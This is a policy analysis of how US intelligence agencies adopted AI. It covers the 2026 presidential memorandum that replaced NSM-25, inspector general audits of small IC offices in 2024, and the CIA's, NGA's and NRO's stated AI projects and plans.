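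### The 2026 presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster. Much of it resembles the 2019 strategy. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can and to develop their own where security or the mission requires it. It also orders joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days, more intelligence on foreign AI, and training for staff. The memorandum never mentions AIM, and an official could have reached these aims without reading the strategy, because they follow from the same facts about who builds the best models and who holds the secret data.

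The memorandum also addresses the danger posed by suppliers, which the strategy barely considered. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

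The most important provision for ICD 505 is a sentence that "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", because ICD 505 relies on NSM-25 for its impact assessments and for the minimum contents of its risk framework. The "associated guidance" almost certainly includes NSM-25's companion framework, which contained the detailed restrictions.

The rest of ICD 505 probably remains in force. NSPM-11 does not name it and leaves the directive's legal authorities in place. The memorandum also directs agencies to update their policies once new guidance is out, which implies that those policies still exist. The directive's registry, audits, labels and rule on human responsibility do not depend on NSM-25.

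It is harder to tell whether the safeguards still apply. Arguably, ODNI made NSM-25's restrictions its own by writing them into ICD 505, so they bind until ODNI removes them. But one could also argue that a requirement to follow a rescinded document has no content. It is unclear whether ODNI has revised ICD 505 since June to settle the matter.

In the memorandum, the White House argues that previous administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and created dangerous dependence on single vendors. It says rivals were meanwhile deploying AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It says the safeguards are the Constitution, existing law and the chain of command, and that commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The memorandum gives no example of an intelligence project that NSM-25 delayed, so the charge of bureaucracy is difficult to assess.

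The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, objects that general promises are a poor substitute for specific rules. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the framework accompanying NSM-25 prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum contains no equivalent. EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because those protections cover many noncitizens too.

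EPIC is right that the text lacks bans on specific uses. An instruction to obey the law leaves each agency to work out what its analysts may not do with each new tool. EPIC's point about citizens matters less in practice for now, because Executive Order 12333 and its guidelines protect "US persons", who include permanent residents, and the memorandum does not repeal them.

The memorandum gave officials until 3 September 2026, 90 days after its signing, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems that was consistent, as far as appropriate, with the rules for the rest of the government. Common testing methods and a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance were due a month later. These documents could restore some of what NSM-25 required. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues by 3 September.

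## How far agencies came to rely on AI

### What officials described in 2018

Several agencies were already using AI while ODNI was finishing its strategy. La'Naia Jones, then the IC's deputy chief information officer, gave three examples at a September 2018 conference, Nextgov reported. The NSA was using AI to help people process foreign languages. Commercial tools could not fully handle the complex languages and poor audio involved, so the agency had reorganised the work to keep producing new training data. At NGA, software sorted imagery and picked out targets such as safe houses and airfields, which analysts had previously found by hand. The NRO used AI to detect activity and find the useful parts of what it collected each day.

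Jones described deployments but gave no figures for accuracy or time saved. In each case, the machine sorted the material first and a person then interpreted it. The closest thing to a measurement from that year is Robert Cardillo's count of the observations that algorithms had drawn from NGA's imagery, which shows how much the software produced but not how much of it analysts used.

Some early use went beyond sorting. The agencies first used AI that produces text or images in about 2019, the year of the strategy, according to Bajak's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). In 2024 they still thought it best to treat such systems like a "crazy, drunk friend".

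### What auditors found in 2024

The most detailed public evidence comes from audits by the IC's inspectors general. The 2022 Act that directed agencies to adopt AI faster also required the inspectors general to audit their progress within two years. The auditors worked mainly from interviews and documents, so they could count policies and tools but not measure how well the tools worked.

*Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), from the department's Office of Inspector General, covers the office that runs intelligence work across the department. *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, covers the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), both members of the IC. *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*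 (2025), from the Treasury Office of Inspector General, covers a small office that analyses financial intelligence.

| | Energy | Justice | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of audit work | February to October 2024 | Up to September 2024 | July to September 2024 |
| Provisions of the Act counted | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| Provisions met | 1 | FBI 3, DEA office 4 | 3 |
| Provisions that depended on ODNI | 11 | 10 | 16 that required ODNI to consult or coordinate, and 3 awaiting its guidelines |
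| AI in use | Tools from other agencies | FBI still compiling its inventory; DEA office 1 tool | None |

The totals differ because each team counted the same Act's requirements in its own way, so they can't be compared as scores. Energy's figures are inconsistent even within one report. The summary lists one requirement as met, but an appendix marks a second as complete because ODNI had given agency heads the power in February 2024 to sign flexible research agreements worth up to $75 million each, though the Energy office had not yet used that power.

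Meeting a provision is also a poor measure of how much AI an office uses. The DEA office got credit for a pilot programme on promising technology although it had chosen not to submit any projects. Treasury's intelligence office had appointed a chief AI officer but had no AI for that officer to oversee.

The DEA office's one AI tool, which another IC agency built and vetted, sorts and summarises foreign open-source reporting on drugs. Energy's office also used other agencies' AI, while planning several systems of its own. This borrowing is a modest success for the AIM principle that one agency's work should serve the rest, though it can be explained without a central AIM institution.

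Most of the DEA office's work was still manual. Each month its staff reviewed thousands of investigative reports and produced about 800 intelligence products without automation. Saving an hour on each product with AI would free about 800 hours a month, roughly the time of five full-time analysts. The office had no backlog, so AI would save staff time but would not uncover unread intelligence.

Department of Energy officials told auditors they didn't know whether ODNI had issued standards for acquiring and using AI. In the meantime, they were relying on the IC's data strategy for 2023 to 2025 and on the AIM strategy. This is good evidence that agencies still consulted the 2019 document five years later. It also suggests that little had replaced it, since officials were using a document with no binding rules in place of policy.

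ODNI caused much of the delay. Officials in the IC inspector general's office confirmed to Justice's auditors in August 2024 that ODNI had not acted on nine of the ten outstanding provisions. On the tenth, a plan for recruiting AI staff, it had only asked agencies what they lacked. Treasury's staff said ODNI had consulted them on 2 of the 16 provisions that required consultation or coordination. Energy's auditors learned after their fieldwork that ODNI had begun circulating a draft AI policy and requesting data for other tasks.

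The audit of ODNI itself was more favorable. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), auditors found in December 2024 that ODNI had coordinated with the other agencies "through various means" and was still carrying out the Act. The two accounts can both be true if ODNI's meetings with agencies about AI rarely dealt with the Act's specific provisions. The auditors also found that parts of ODNI were developing, buying or using AI and that "some barriers" stood in the way of faster adoption. They made no recommendations, and the details are classified. The Inspector General later said the office's discussions with Congress about ODNI's use of AI had led to several provisions in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026.

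The public result for the NSA is one sentence in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which describes the agency's governance of AI as still evolving and finds room for stronger oversight. It doesn't give the number of AI systems, so readers can't tell from it how far the language work of 2018 had spread.

### The barriers that remained

In 2019 ODNI hoped to keep costs down by buying what industry had already built, but small offices could not afford even that. Treasury's staff called money their main barrier. They sought funds to explore AI in the 2025 budget, but the department left the request out. Energy's office did not expect enough money before fiscal year 2026. The DEA office tried to buy automation tools but did not get them because the DEA preferred systems that would serve the whole agency. Because these offices sit inside departments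 whose main work is not intelligence, an IC-wide strategy could do little about their lack of money unless it came with funding.

ODNI's hiring plans had not solved the shortage of skilled people. The FBI told auditors that many applicants with the right technical skills could not pass its background investigations. It also paid less than industry and some other agencies, and offered non-agent staff fewer chances of promotion. The Justice Department's chief AI officer said the department had not used its existing legal powers to attract technical staff. At the Energy Department's intelligence office, the chief information officer had no experience implementing AI and was concentrating on securing the network.

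Agencies were supposed to fix their computing early. Five years later, Energy's intelligence office was running outdated systems, and its plan for new ones did not account for AI. Treasury's office still had to finish moving to a secure cloud service and then reconfigure its applications. FBI staff said that moving data and AI tools between networks at different classification levels was complicated and needed more money. These problems matter more than a missing policy, which an office can fix by issuing a document.

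Lack of guidance was the barrier most clearly within ODNI's control, and in January 2025 ODNI issued ICD 505, which supplied much of the missing guidance. The FBI's experience suggests that repeated changes in guidance can also slow adoption. Its AI Ethics Council approved 20 proposed uses of AI between January 2022 and July 2024, taking 40 days on average. By July 2024 another 17 had been waiting an average of 173 days, and one had waited 302. The council had paused all but urgent reviews that year because of new federal rules, and it was reworking its process in expectation of NSM-25, which lasted less than two years.

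The FBI's 20 approvals may leave out much of its use of AI for intelligence, because uses on national security systems were originally exempt from the council's review.

The FBI also raised a problem that ODNI had given little attention in 2019. Suppliers may build AI into ordinary software without telling the buyer, and few provide a full list of a product's components. Staff could therefore use AI without knowing it and without the FBI having reviewed it, so any inventory of AI tools is likely to undercount them.

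The three audits are strong evidence that some small offices used little AI in 2024, but weak evidence about the CIA or NGA. Apart from the FBI, the audited offices are small members of the IC, and the DEA's is the smallest. All the fieldwork took place in 2024, before ICD 505, although Treasury's report came out in April 2025. Treasury's auditors thought its office would probably not be among the first to adopt AI and might depend on larger agencies. Energy's auditors excluded AI that other intelligence agencies pay the department's national laboratories to develop.

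### The CIA's plans and claims

The CIA has said the most in public about its use of AI. Lakshmi Raman, the director of its AI office, called AI "a strategic necessity" in May 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). That was a statement of intent. Deputy Director Michael Ellis gave more detail in a speech on 9 April 2026.

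Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The number suggests broad activity, but he did not break it down, and a project can be anything from an early experiment to a tool that thousands of officers use.

He also said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes the report as written with no human involvement. An AI system may have drafted a report that analysts then checked and corrected, or the CIA may have issued one that no analyst had touched. Either way, the agency used AI in its central product, which went well beyond the sorting that Jones described in 2018. Producing one report doesn't show that AI brought a benefit, because the report's value depends on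 whether it was accurate and whether anyone acted on it.

Ellis said the CIA planned to build AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use, within two years by Semafor's account. They would edit drafts for clarity, check them against the agency's standards of analysis, and pick out trends for people to review. Most of this is routine work that supports an analyst's judgment.

One task on Ellis's list, to "help draft key judgments", is harder to classify. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. Ellis said the assistants would not do analysts' thinking for them, but drafting a conclusion is part of reaching it. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may accept a judgment she would not have formed from the evidence, especially if the draft reads well and she is short of time. Whether the assistant supports her judgment or partly replaces it will depend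 on how the CIA has her use it, for example whether she must write down her own view first.

Ellis's longer-term plan would go beyond the augmentation that gave the AIM Initiative its name. He said that within a decade, CIA officers would manage teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

CIA Director John Ratcliffe made the broadest claim in a speech to an Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June 2026. He said that "widespread adoption of AI is transforming the way we do business", according to the CIA's prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). Ratcliffe was the person best placed to know how widely the agency had deployed AI, but he gave no number of users, hours saved or errors avoided. He also did not credit AI with the operations in Venezuela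 and Iran that he presented as successes. He described the search for an American airman shot down over Iran as "technology-enabled", which could cover much besides AI.

Ratcliffe did give figures for procurement. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. Under a new system, the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and was working towards completing most purchases each within that time. This is progress on an obstacle that ODNI identified in 2019, but the figures cover all kinds of technology, not just AI, and they don't measure how much analysts benefit from the tools.

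Buying faster also ties the agency more closely to its suppliers. Ellis said the CIA wanted several suppliers and "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. He did not name Anthropic, but Defense One connects the remark with a dispute over the company's refusal to ease restrictions that kept its models out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Ellis's concern about relying on one supplier suggests that the CIA already depends on commercial models or soon expects to.

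### Imagery and satellites

NGA has said publicly that it increasingly uses AI for work that analysts once did by hand. Frank Whitworth, then its director, told The Cipher Brief that NGA trained models for imagery analysis. He acknowledged that everybody wanted "a report card" and said there were "some metrics". The most useful metric would be how often the models missed an object or reported one that wasn't there, compared with analysts looking at the same images.

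By May 2026 NGA was using more AI to process its growing volume of data, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. This is evidence that the agency had deployed AI, mainly for routine processing. But Brett Markham, its deputy director, warned that expectations exceeded what the agency could do, with some people wanting to know "everything about everything all the time". Faster processing seems to have increased demand as well as helping to meet it, which makes the gap that worried ODNI in 2019 difficult to close. AI also cannot supply images that no satellite has taken.

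NGA's new director, Michelle Bredenkamp, announced in her first major speech that the agency had created a Rapid Capabilities Office to bring in commercial technology faster. The office's existence doesn't show how much analysts use AI.

The NRO's concern has shifted from finding useful data to understanding how AI analyzes it. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'explainability' is a 'major concern' for National Reconnaissance Office*, the agency's outgoing director, Chris Scolese, said it was expanding work to let analysts see how AI reaches its results. ODNI had asked for this in 2019. Analysts need explanations more when they have to rely on the machine's analysis than when software is only used to prioritize images, which they can judge themselves. Scolese's concern therefore suggests that the NRO is using AI, or preparing to use it, for more than the triage of 2018.

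### Promised and observed reliance

ODNI forecast that agencies would rely more on machines but set no target, so almost any increase would fulfil the forecast. The public record supports an increase. In 2018 officials described software that sorted speech, images and sensor data, and by 2026 the CIA had used AI to generate a finished report. There is much less public evidence about whether intelligence improved as a result, because the clearest figures count projects and purchases.

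The increase was also uneven, although ODNI wanted a common effort. In 2024, Treasury's intelligence office had no AI and the DEA's had one borrowed tool. A year later, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects. These figures are from different years, and a small office needs fewer tools, but the difference in resources is plain. Larger agencies could narrow the gap at low cost by sharing their tools, provided the smaller offices have computers that can run them.

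Adoption also departed from the order ODNI had planned, which put data first and machine-written prose last. In June 2026 Ratcliffe said the CIA was undertaking an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise its data, combine its holdings and train officers to use them. ODNI had called this task immediate seven years earlier, but the CIA was still working on it after producing its first AI-generated intelligence report. This is probably because commercial language models learn to write from public text, so the CIA could get a model that drafted well without first organising its own files.
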